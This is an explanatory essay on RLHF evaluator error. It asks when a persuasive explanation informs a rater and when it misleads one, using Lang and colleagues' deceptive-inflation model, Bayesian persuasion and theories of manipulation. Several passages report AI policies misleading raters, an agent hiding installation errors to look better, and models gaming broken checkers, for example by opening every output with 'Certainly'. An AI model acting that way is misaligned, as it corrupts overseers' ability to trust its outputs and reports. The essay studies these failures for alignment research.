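# Do Clear, Persuasive Explanations of Correct Answers Count as Induced Evaluator Error?

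## Why a higher rating can mean two different things

Developers train language models partly by having a person or another model rate answers, then making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Whoever judges the answers is the evaluator (a rater in labelling work, a judge in debate). The model being trained is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an output for each input. Because the evaluator's opinion determines the reward, a policy can get more reward by changing that opinion, and AI safety researchers have long worried that it will do so by misleading the evaluator. The question is whether a clear, persuasive explanation of a correct answer raises the same worry.

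In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave paid raters three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a little under 4,000 words) and a question about it with two possible answers. Just reading the passage takes a quarter of an hour at ordinary speed. Suppose the passage is a story, the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and the right answer is that the captain discovered the orders were forged. The model first gives this answer without an explanation. The rater has skimmed two pages and puts the chance that it is right at 50%. Then the model gives the same answer with an explanation, which quotes the decisive line and points to the scene where the captain compares two signatures. The rater finds the scene, reads it and raises the estimate to 75%.

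Suppose the model instead gives the wrong answer, that a storm forced the ship back. Without an explanation, the rater also rates this answer at 50%. The model's explanation is as fluent as the one for the correct answer. It quotes a real line about the weather but leaves out that the storm had passed before the ship turned. The rater finds the line and raises the rating to 75%. Both ratings rise by 25 points, so someone who saw only the ratings could not tell the two cases apart.

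### How training on feedback works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the contractors' choices. The agent trained to maximise the predicted reward, and contractors compared new clips as its behaviour changed. They judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

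The procedure for language models is much the same, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) lay out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and from examples of good responses. The evaluator sees two responses to one prompt, A and B, and picks one. The reward model r gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices under this rule:

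P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that evaluators will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the evaluators' judgments and may score unfamiliar text inaccurately.

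Training on AI feedback uses the same process but replaces the human rater with a language model, mainly to save money. For some mathematics and code, developers can instead use a program to check the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that this works only where an objective check exists, and that even there it captures a narrow idea of quality.

A stored comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice, but not the reason for the choice. A reward model can learn from the two explanations of why the captain turned back that answers with a quotation and a confident conclusion score well. Whether it also learns to favour correct readings of the story depends on what the other comparisons contain.

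### What evaluators miss

Raters outside experiments have also had as little as three minutes. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relays a Bloomberg finding that this sometimes happened to contractors grading Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. A Guardian report of September 2025, reposted under the title *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater on Google's Gemini models whose time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Google responded in a statement, quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. The reports are therefore good evidence about raters' working conditions but weaker evidence about what goes into training.

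*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, offers similar evidence. More than half of the workers whose tasks had an estimated time felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints are probably over-represented.

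More time would help with the ship's captain, but not when a rater cannot see the relevant facts at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and redirects its error messages away from the screen. The user sees no errors and cannot tell whether the installation worked. Similarly, a chatbot that browses the web draws on pages its user never opens. Some judgements also need knowledge or concentration that the evaluator lacks. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) mentions deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law.

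An evaluator can be wrong only relative to some standard. The standard here is the full-information judgement, which is the verdict the evaluator would reach with all the relevant evidence, enough time and the skill to use them. Irving and Askell describe a person who has had their biases pointed out, has access to all the world's knowledge and can think for as long as they like. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss systems more capable than their overseers. Their ideal is feedback as good as a human would give if they understood all the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit.

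Nobody can carry out either procedure, and Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements may not converge however long they think. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing questions with a known answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, three to five people with no time limit had decided which answer was correct. In their programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average. But answer keys sometimes contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automated rewards, that the reference solutions are faulty for 11% of one widely used programming benchmark.

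Evaluator error is the gap between the actual judgement and the full-information judgement. The full-information judgement is 100% for the forged orders, and the explanation cut the error from 50 points to 25. It is 0% for the storm, and the explanation raised the error from 50 points to 75.

### Noise and induced error

Some rater error is exogenous, meaning it would occur whatever the policy did. Raters misclick and get tired. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, however much better one option is.

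The same project also had a different kind of error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. On screen it appeared to be grasping the object, and evaluators approved. This is induced evaluator error, which the policy's own output creates or enlarges. The researchers addressed it by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. Like the hand's position, the lines changed what evaluators saw and how they judged it, but it would be odd to call the lines a trick.

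A rater's preference for long answers is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues suggest that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Raters have this preference before the policy writes anything, but they misjudge a padded answer only once the policy has padded it, so that error counts as induced. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw a distinction that handles such cases. They call an error random if, given whether the output is right, the error does not depend on the question or the output, and systematic if it does. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors.

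The two have very different effects on training. Suppose an evaluator randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. Training still favors right answers, though the difference in reward is 60% of what it would be under a perfect evaluator, and changing an answer's style can't improve its odds of being accepted. Over many examples, the errors largely cancel out. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark although the rewards for 40% of its training questions had the wrong sign, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But in the same line of work, another model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, and under a fixed training budget, noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

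Induced error does not cancel out, because the policy moves towards it. Egashira and colleagues showed this with sums of decimal numbers and a deliberately broken checker. One version of the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The model started opening its outputs with that word, and its accuracy stalled below the level clean training achieved. Another version accepted anything containing "python". The model learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and by Gupta and Joshi's account it ended with 0.6% of its sums right, against 85.6% for the model with a sound checker. A low error rate before training is poor protection, because this can happen even when hardly any outputs contain the trigger at the start.

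The same logic applies to human raters, though these figures should not be, because people don't judge answers the way a keyword filter does. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from and still fail when used to train a policy, because training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimising research for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument is theoretical, but readers in the study by Wen and colleagues did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained for approval.

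Another broken checker, which is directly relevant to good explanations, rejected correct answers that used a common way of setting off formulas. The model dropped the formatting, began to receive proper rewards, and finished about as accurate as the model trained with a sound checker. It had learned to raise its score by changing how it presented correct answers, and the checker made fewer mistakes as it did so.

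### Influence is not yet manipulation

An output can change a rating without manipulating the evaluator. Any evaluator who reads an answer will be influenced by it, including one who checks a quotation or follows a proof. Feedback that no output could influence would be free of manipulation but also useless, since it would give every answer the same reward. Influence is necessary for induced error but not sufficient, as the forged signatures show.

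A better test is whether the explanation moved the evaluator closer to the full-information judgement. If it did, it reduced error, however persuasive it was, and if it moved the evaluator further away, it induced error. Formal models make this precise by defining informing and misleading in terms of an estimate and the truth. By this test, the explanation of the forged orders does not count as induced evaluator error, but the explanation of the storm does.

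The test applies to one judgement at a time, but training rewards habits. Suppose one policy finds the relevant scene and bases its answer on it, while another guesses an answer and then looks for a line that seems to support it. When the guess happens to be right, both policies may write identical paragraphs about the signatures and earn the same reward. The rater has been correctly informed in each case, but in the second, training has strengthened a habit that will lead the policy to defend a wrong answer, such as the storm, with equal conviction. A single accepted answer can't show which habit earned the reward. To find out, one has to see how the policy's explanations affect evaluators when its answers are wrong as well as when they are right.

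Several proposals for supervising capable models depend on this distinction because they work by persuading someone. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. Shah and colleagues say that the honest strategy of telling the truth "and explaining it well" must be able to win, which requires good reasons to persuade a judge more than bad ones do. In consultancy, which serves as a comparison for debate, a single model argues for one answer. The judge can benefit only if they can detect some difference between the case for a right answer and the case for a wrong one.

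A solution is legible if a less capable checker can tell whether it is correct. Training for legibility makes sense only if a policy may legitimately act to get its correct solutions recognised. Rater assistance gives the evaluator help from a model, often a critique of the answer. In an example from Shah and colleagues, the assistant would point to a flaw in a few lines of a contract several thousand pages long, and the rater would read those lines and decide. The critique helps only if it changes the rater's mind. Shah and colleagues also warn that a rater "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation may come to defer every time, whether or not the assistant is right.

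## Formal models of informing and misleading an evaluator

Lang and colleagues, who described the assistant that redirects its error messages, also modeled such cases mathematically. They assign everything a policy does a true value and an apparent value, which is how good it looks to an evaluator who sees only part of it. Training raises the apparent value. Whether the evaluator ends up better or worse informed depends on the true value.

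### What something is worth and what it looks worth

In the model, a policy acts in steps, and each step leaves its environment in some state. Each state has a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a whole run is the return, G. For a language model that answers a single question, G is the full-information judgement expressed in points.

The evaluator does not see the states. They see observations, such as the lines of a log file, and several different runs may leave the same log. The evaluator therefore holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each run that could have produced what they saw. The apparent return, G_obs, is the average of G under that belief:

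G_obs = sum over possible runs of (probability the evaluator gives the run) × (G of the run)

Lang and colleagues assume that an evaluator comparing two runs follows the same rule that reward models use, with G_obs as the score. Given enough of these comparisons, a reward model learns G_obs up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then searches for the policy with the highest J_obs, the average G_obs, whereas the developers wanted a high J, the average G.

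The gap between the two returns can go either way, so it has two names:

E+ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimation error

E− = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimation error

If a run is worth 10 but the evaluator thinks it is worth 6, the underestimation error E− is 4 and the overestimation error E+ is 0. Each error is averaged separately over all of a policy's runs. A policy misleads the evaluator when it increases either average and informs them when it decreases either. By this definition, a policy that makes its runs look worse than they are also misleads the evaluator, although training doesn't reward this.

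In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Stopping after the drivers earns 1 point, and installing both earns 11. Trying CUDA and failing earns −4, or −5 if the agent hides the failure, because the user minds not being told. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that logs everything earns 3.5 on average and appears to earn 3.5. An agent that suppresses error messages earns only 3 on average. But when its installation fails, the log shows only the drivers, so the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure (−5) from an agent that stopped after the drivers (1). If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, the failure appears to be worth −2. Averaged with the successes, the agent appears to earn 4.5, an average overestimation error of 1.5, so training selects it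 over the agent that logs everything.

The evaluator could remove the incentive by being more suspicious, but they would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator, the agents' behaviour switched at the calculated threshold.

### Two failures and a theorem

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

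Overjustification is the less obvious failure, since the evaluator ends up knowing more. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest of the hour for planning. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor understands that work more fully and accurately, but they have no time left to plan.

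An evaluator who is too suspicious can cause the same problem in the software example. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failed installation will rate this policy at −4.4. Training then favours an agent that attempts the installation and logs the failure that usually follows, for a true average of −2.5, which is 3.5 points worse than stopping after the drivers.

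Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gives a household example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview. A child who has to clean the house carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents, who are trying to watch television, will notice. Emmons contrasts this with costly signalling in economics, because the burden here falls on the parents rather than on the sender of the signal. Filan replies that someone worried about an AI's mistakes, or planning its successor, might welcome the extra information. That is a fair objection to the label "overjustification". If being able to check the work is valuable in itself, and G includes that value, some apparent overjustification is no longer a loss.

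The main theorem says that these two failures cover every case of a certain kind. Suppose training finds a policy that is the best for appearances but not truly the best. Compared with a truly optimal policy, it must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof needs little more than subtraction. For any run, G_obs − G equals E+ − E−, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over runs gives

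J_obs − J = (average E+) − (average E−)

The trained policy looks at least as good as the optimal one but is worse, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the trained policy must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with a higher apparent return, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with a lower true return.

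Most of the theorem's assumptions are used to show that training maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator. A given state must always produce the same observation. There must be enough comparisons to determine the evaluator's choice probabilities, and the evaluator must weigh options by their expected value. The learning system must also treat the verdicts as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues concede that people don't compute expected values like this, but they consider the assumption optimistic because they expect real evaluators to cause at least as many problems.

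Whether a policy counts as deceptive depends on the reference policy it is compared with. Emmons gives the example of a policy that does nothing, so a person never learns the name on page 79 of the phone book. It would be strange to call this deceptive merely because another policy might have read the page aloud. The definitions avoid this by counting only errors about value and by using the truly optimal policy as the reference. Filan points out, however, that if the optimal policy teaches people exceptionally well, an ordinary policy that teaches less can count as deceptive.

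The definitions do not refer to what the policy knows or intends. Emmons says this was deliberate, because trial and error in training can produce behaviour that exploits an evaluator's mistakes without any reasoning about the evaluator. Philosophers disagree over whether deception or manipulation requires knowledge or intent.

A policy can also be the wrong choice without being overrated. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action looks exactly like a disastrous one, so training selects a third action, which is somewhat better than it looks. The evaluator underrates the chosen policy, but it is still the wrong one. The evaluator lacks evidence that would distinguish the best action from the disastrous one.

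### From logs to explanations

An explanation could supply that, but Lang and colleagues leave explanations out of their model. They assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and they set aside the case of an AI that tells people how its actions turned out, such as a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. Applying the model to persuasive answers therefore extends it.

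A follow-up by Lang and Forré (2025), *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, gives the extension some support. In its model, the evaluator values features of what the AI did. G is the sum of the strengths of these features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but uses the strengths they believe to be present. The two can differ even when the evaluator can see everything. Lang and Forré mention a person who reads an entire attempted proof but lacks the competence to judge whether it is correct.

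In the simplest case, correctness is the only feature and is worth 10 points. An evaluator who thinks a correct answer has a 60% chance of being right will value it at 6 points. An explanation can change that belief, but it can also make the answer less valuable, for instance by using up space or the reader's time.

| Answer | True worth | Looks worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unexplained | 10 | 6 | 4 too low |
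| Correct, explained at no cost | 10 | 10 | none |
| Correct, explained at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | none |
| Wrong, unexplained | 0 | 3 | 3 too high |
| Wrong, explained persuasively | 0 | 8 | 8 too high |

Every explanation in the table raises the apparent worth of its answer. One explanation of the correct answer removes a 4-point underestimate without making the answer worse, so it is neither overjustification nor deceptive inflation. The other also leaves the evaluator with an accurate estimate, but it makes the answer slightly worse. This is overjustification, which is a fault in the policy but not an induced evaluator error, because the evaluator's estimate is correct. The persuasive explanation of the wrong answer adds 5 points of overestimation and is deceptive inflation.

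The table also shows which answer training would select from different sets of options. If the policy can choose among the unexplained correct answer, the correct answer with a costly explanation and the persuasive wrong answer, training selects the costly explanation, which scores 9, against 8 for the wrong answer and 6 for the unexplained one. If the policy can't explain correct answers, training selects the wrong answer. If explanations are free, the explained correct answer scores highest, at 10, and is both the true and the apparent optimum. In this example, forbidding the policy to argue for correct answers would make the outcome worse unless it also lost the ability to argue for wrong ones.

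The labels are slightly awkward in some cases. Compared with the unexplained correct answer, the persuasive wrong answer counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because its underestimation error is lower (0 instead of 4) and so is its true worth. But its underestimation error is 0 only because there is nothing in it to underestimate, so it is odd to call the answer too thoroughly justified. "Overjustification" is most useful when the answer stays the same and only the explanation changes.

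### When a true answer's explanation still misleads

An explanation of a correct answer can still lead an evaluator to overrate it. Suppose an answer is correct but omits an important exception, so it is worth 7 points. Without an explanation, the evaluator would rate it 5. After reading a confident explanation that also ignores the exception, they rate it 9. The explanation has led them to accept a true conclusion, but their rating is no more accurate, because it has gone from 2 points too low to 2 points too high.

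A policy also uses the same style on right and wrong answers. In a simple example, correct answers are worth 10 points and wrong ones 0, and a fluent style raises the evaluator's ratings of correct answers from 6 to 9 and of wrong ones from 3 to 6. If 80% of the policy's answers are correct, the style reduces the evaluator's average error from 3.8 points to 2. If only 20% are correct, it increases the error from 3.2 to 5. The style has the same effect on ratings in both cases, so whether it makes the evaluator more accurate depends on how often the policy is right. It doesn't help the evaluator tell right answers from wrong ones.

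Under Lang and colleagues' definition, the style counts as deceptive inflation relative to the plain style because it increases the average overestimation error and the average apparent return at both levels of accuracy. This holds even where the style more than halves the error on most answers. Someone who cares about total error would call the first policy's style informative on balance, while someone who cares mainly about wrong answers being accepted would agree with the definition.

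Pairwise comparisons add a further problem, because raising the evaluator's estimate of one answer lowers the other relative to it. If two correct answers are both worth 10 and both look worth 6, the evaluator picks each half the time, which is correct because the two underestimates cancel out. If a perfect explanation then raises the estimate of one answer to 10, the evaluator prefers that answer 98% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score the unexplained answer 4 points lower, although the two are equally good. Some of that gap is justified if clarity is part of what makes an answer valuable. If it isn't, the explanation has made the evaluator's judgement of one answer more accurate but the comparison less accurate. Explaining both answers equally well would remove this error.

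The identity behind the theorem holds wherever G_obs comes from, so it still applies when the evaluator sees explanations instead of logs. But in the model, the evaluator turns observations into beliefs in a fixed way. A person who reads a hundred fluent explanations may learn to trust or distrust fluency, and would then judge the next explanation differently.

### The prosecutor and the rational judge

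In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether an interested party could sway a perfectly rational listener while reporting everything honestly. The paper is about economics, not AI, but it is directly relevant to explanations that contain only true statements.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The prosecutor must then report the full outcome to the judge, who knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

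With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones, while clearing the remaining 4/7. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
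| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge sees an incriminating report and works out the chance of guilt by Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | incriminated) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

At a 50% probability of guilt, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts. If the investigation incriminated slightly fewer innocent defendants, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and the prosecutor would lose very few convictions. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

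The judge is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, or 70% of the total. Acquitting everyone would also have been right 70% of the time. The evidence has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals (false rejections, in an evaluator's terms) with 30 wrongful convictions (false acceptances).

A rational judge's beliefs must still average the 30% they started from, but this is the prosecutor's only constraint. The beliefs meet it if the judge thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are 0% likely. The prosecutor loses nothing when a report lowers the judge's belief, because the judge was going to acquit that defendant anyway. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore clears some of the innocent completely and raises the judge's belief in everyone else's guilt just enough to convict.

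Lang and colleagues' measures can be applied to the same case if a guilty defendant counts as 1, an innocent one counts as 0, and the judge's probability of guilt is the apparent value. Before the investigation, the judge overrates each innocent defendant by 0.3 and underrates each guilty one by 0.7, so overestimation and underestimation error each average 0.21 over all defendants. After it, each averages 0.15, and the average apparent value is still 0.3. By these measures the prosecutor has informed the judge without deceptive inflation, yet the verdicts are no more accurate than before.

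The prosecutor can gain because the judge gives a verdict rather than a probability. The prosecutor gets the full payoff if the judge's estimated probability of guilt is above 50%, and nothing if it is below. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly will, on average, rate it at its true worth, so that J_obs equals J. They call this case unrealistic. The prosecutor example shows that even this ideal evaluator is fully protected only when the reward depends on the average estimate. If the policy is rewarded whenever an evaluator clicks "correct", it can gain by moving many answers just past the threshold for acceptance.

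### Choosing which true evidence to show

A policy that quotes from a long passage has more freedom than the prosecutor, who commits to an investigation and can't suppress a result after seeing it. The explanation that blamed the storm for the ship's return relied on the kind of omission that the prosecutor's legal duty rules out.

Raters also know less than the judge about how the evidence was selected. The judge discounts an incriminating report because they know how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. Suppose the judge wrongly believed that this happened to only one innocent defendant in seven. An incriminating report would then raise their estimate of guilt to 75%, and the prosecutor could switch to an investigation that incriminates everybody. The judge would convict all 100 defendants, of whom only 30 are guilty. The judge's accuracy stayed at 70% because they knew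 how the prosecutor selects the evidence, and a rater with three minutes and one explanation has little chance to learn how a policy selects its quotations. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) includes this difference in its model of an algorithm that can highlight only real features of a case, and analyzes naive and sophisticated readers separately.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the prosecutor's problem to many facts at once, with an AI as the informed party. The human tries to guess a string of ones and zeros and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI knows the string and wants the human to guess "one" as often as possible. As in the courtroom, the human knows the AI's rule for choosing messages. If the facts are independent of each other, the human does no better than by ignoring the AI and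 guessing from the base rates. The AI treats each fact as the prosecutor treats a defendant, reporting "one" for just enough of the zeros that the human, on hearing "one", is indifferent between guessing "one" and guessing "zero".

The human can end up better off when the facts are connected, because a message about one fact then carries information about the others, and the AI can't always exaggerate each one separately. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the human's score can rise to at most 1.5 times what it would be without the AI. The largest gain they construct uses six facts and has a ratio of 39 to 31, or about 1.26. These results assume an AI that is indifferent to the truth and chooses the best strategy for itself, so they don't limit what a reader can learn from a policy that benefits from being right.

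A policy that shares the reader's goals may also have to select evidence. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant and a human who want the same outcome but see different things. In one example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant knows which ones are incompatible with the rest of the software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. The human then sees fewer true facts about what is available but installs a version that works. If the human knows the assistant's rule, they also learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown.

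Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to hide anything in this way if it can communicate with the human effortlessly and without limit, because it can tell the human what it knows. They add that real messages take time and effort to read, and that people may misunderstand them.

They also give a case in which the human could have full information but does better without it. A user must choose between two settings of a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth 0. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. The user follows the same choice rule as Lang and colleagues' evaluator, so they are more likely to choose wrongly when the stakes look small. After reading the manual, they pick the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when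 it is worth 7, or about 87% overall. After reading the summary, they expect the better setting to be worth 4 and pick it 98% of the time. Their average payoff rises only slightly, from 3.86 to 3.93, because the summary mostly prevents mistakes when the better setting is worth only 1.

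## Arguments over where explanation ends and manipulation begins

Lang and colleagues' error measures compare an evaluator's beliefs with the truth. They don't measure how the evaluator came to hold those beliefs. Many philosophers think this matters, because pressure or a lie can lead someone to a true belief. If these philosophers are right, some explanations of correct answers are manipulative even though they reduce evaluator error.

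Four explanations of why the ship's captain turned back show where the rival views disagree. Two support the right answer, the forged orders. The first quotes the decisive line and points to the two signatures. The second says only that every published study guide to the story gives this answer, which is true. The other two support the wrong answer, the storm. The third comes from a model that found the line about the weather, overlooked a later line saying the storm had passed, and set out its reasoning openly. The fourth quotes a ship's log entry that the model made up. Suppose each explanation raises the rater's estimate from 50% to 75%.

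### Judging by the result or by the route

We can judge an explanation by its outcome, meaning whether it moved the evaluator towards the judgement they would make with full information. The signatures and the study guides pass this test, while the overlooked line and the invented log entry fail. Tarsney (2024) develops a philosophical version of the test in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. On this account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. The speaker's intentions don't matter, so an honest mistake can be deceptive. This is deliberately harsher than ordinary usage, because Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people usually apply to each other.

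*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, takes a similar position for practical reasons. It uses "deception" for any behaviour that induces false beliefs, because researchers often can't tell whether a model misled someone strategically, and a model that invents facts can also do damage.

Under the process test, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on how it persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define rational persuasion as convincing people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make a person's decision-making worse or less their own. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*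 (2026) draws a similar line between reasons that a person can consciously evaluate and influence that often works covertly.

The signatures pass this test, but the invented log entry does not. The overlooked line fits neither definition well, because the quotation is real and the rater can check the reasoning, but the reasons are not sound. The study guides are also hard to classify, because the rater can examine only a claim about who agrees. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark covering 15 manipulation strategies in conversations with language models, uses the term "authority faking" for borrowing outside endorsement to make a position seem unchallengeable instead of arguing for it. This rule applies whether or not the position is correct.

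Induced evaluator error depends on the outcome, so it can occur without manipulation, as it does with the overlooked line. The study guides may be manipulative without inducing any error.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because real persuasion mixes them. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise while shaming the client about their body. Whether the influence is hidden doesn't settle such cases either. House buyers may know that the estate agent baked cookies for the smell and still be swayed by it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge also knew exactly what the prosecutor was doing.

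In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured process and effect separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement, then either read a set of cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro. Both the cards and the model argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with some participants. With others, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive or invent information.

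In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other model. Both models changed opinions more than the cards did, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two models. For investments and for supplements, the manipulative instructions produced more change on at least one measure. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while maligning a group of people was associated with more.

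Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how far a model will shift people's views. The studies can't show whether those views moved closer to the truth, because the funds and supplements were fictitious and the policies were politically disputed. The eight tactics also don't include misquoting a source or leaving out its key line, so a measure based on them could find no manipulation in the storm explanation.

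### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Most people would excuse the overlooked line because the model wasn't trying to trick anyone. The philosopher Robert Noggle built an account of manipulation on this idea. As Klenk (2024) summarises it in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a manipulator intends to trick someone into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds that what counts as a norm depends on the manipulator's own view. On this account, someone who writes the paragraph knowing that the storm had passed is manipulating the rater, but someone who writes the same paragraph sincerely thinking the weather line settles the question is not.

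Klenk objects that this misses manipulation nobody intends. A website owner can run software that tries several designs and installs whichever sells most. That design may wear customers down when they try to cancel, though nobody planned it. Training on ratings can work the same way.

Klenk's alternative is an indifference criterion. An influence is manipulative if its aim is to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person doesn't explain the choice of means. This can apply to a system without intentions, because one can ask what function an output serves. But applied strictly, the criterion could count even the explanation that quotes the signatures as manipulative. If training kept that style only because raters liked it, its effect on raters explains the choice. Klenk acknowledges the risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative, and suggests comparing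 the actual output with what the system would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The explanation that quotes the signatures passes this test, because anyone trying to inform the rater would quote the same line.

| Explanation | Outcome | Reasons open to scrutiny | Intent to trick | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, signatures quoted | Informs | Yes | None needed | Depends on why the model chose it |
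| Right answer, study guides cited | Informs | Disputed | None, if the model thinks the guides good evidence | Depends on why the model chose it |
| Wrong answer, line overlooked | Misleads | Yes | None | None, if the model was trying to show its evidence |
| Wrong answer, log entry invented | Misleads | No | Present, if the model knows the entry is false | Present |

The last two columns depend on facts about the model that a rater can't see. An honest oversight and a deliberate omission may produce the same paragraph about the weather. *CogManip* addresses this by using the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. It counts a reply as fabrication if the reply gives specific false data or references and the reasoning contains no solid evidence or explicit source. This works only if the written reasoning accurately reflects the information the model had.

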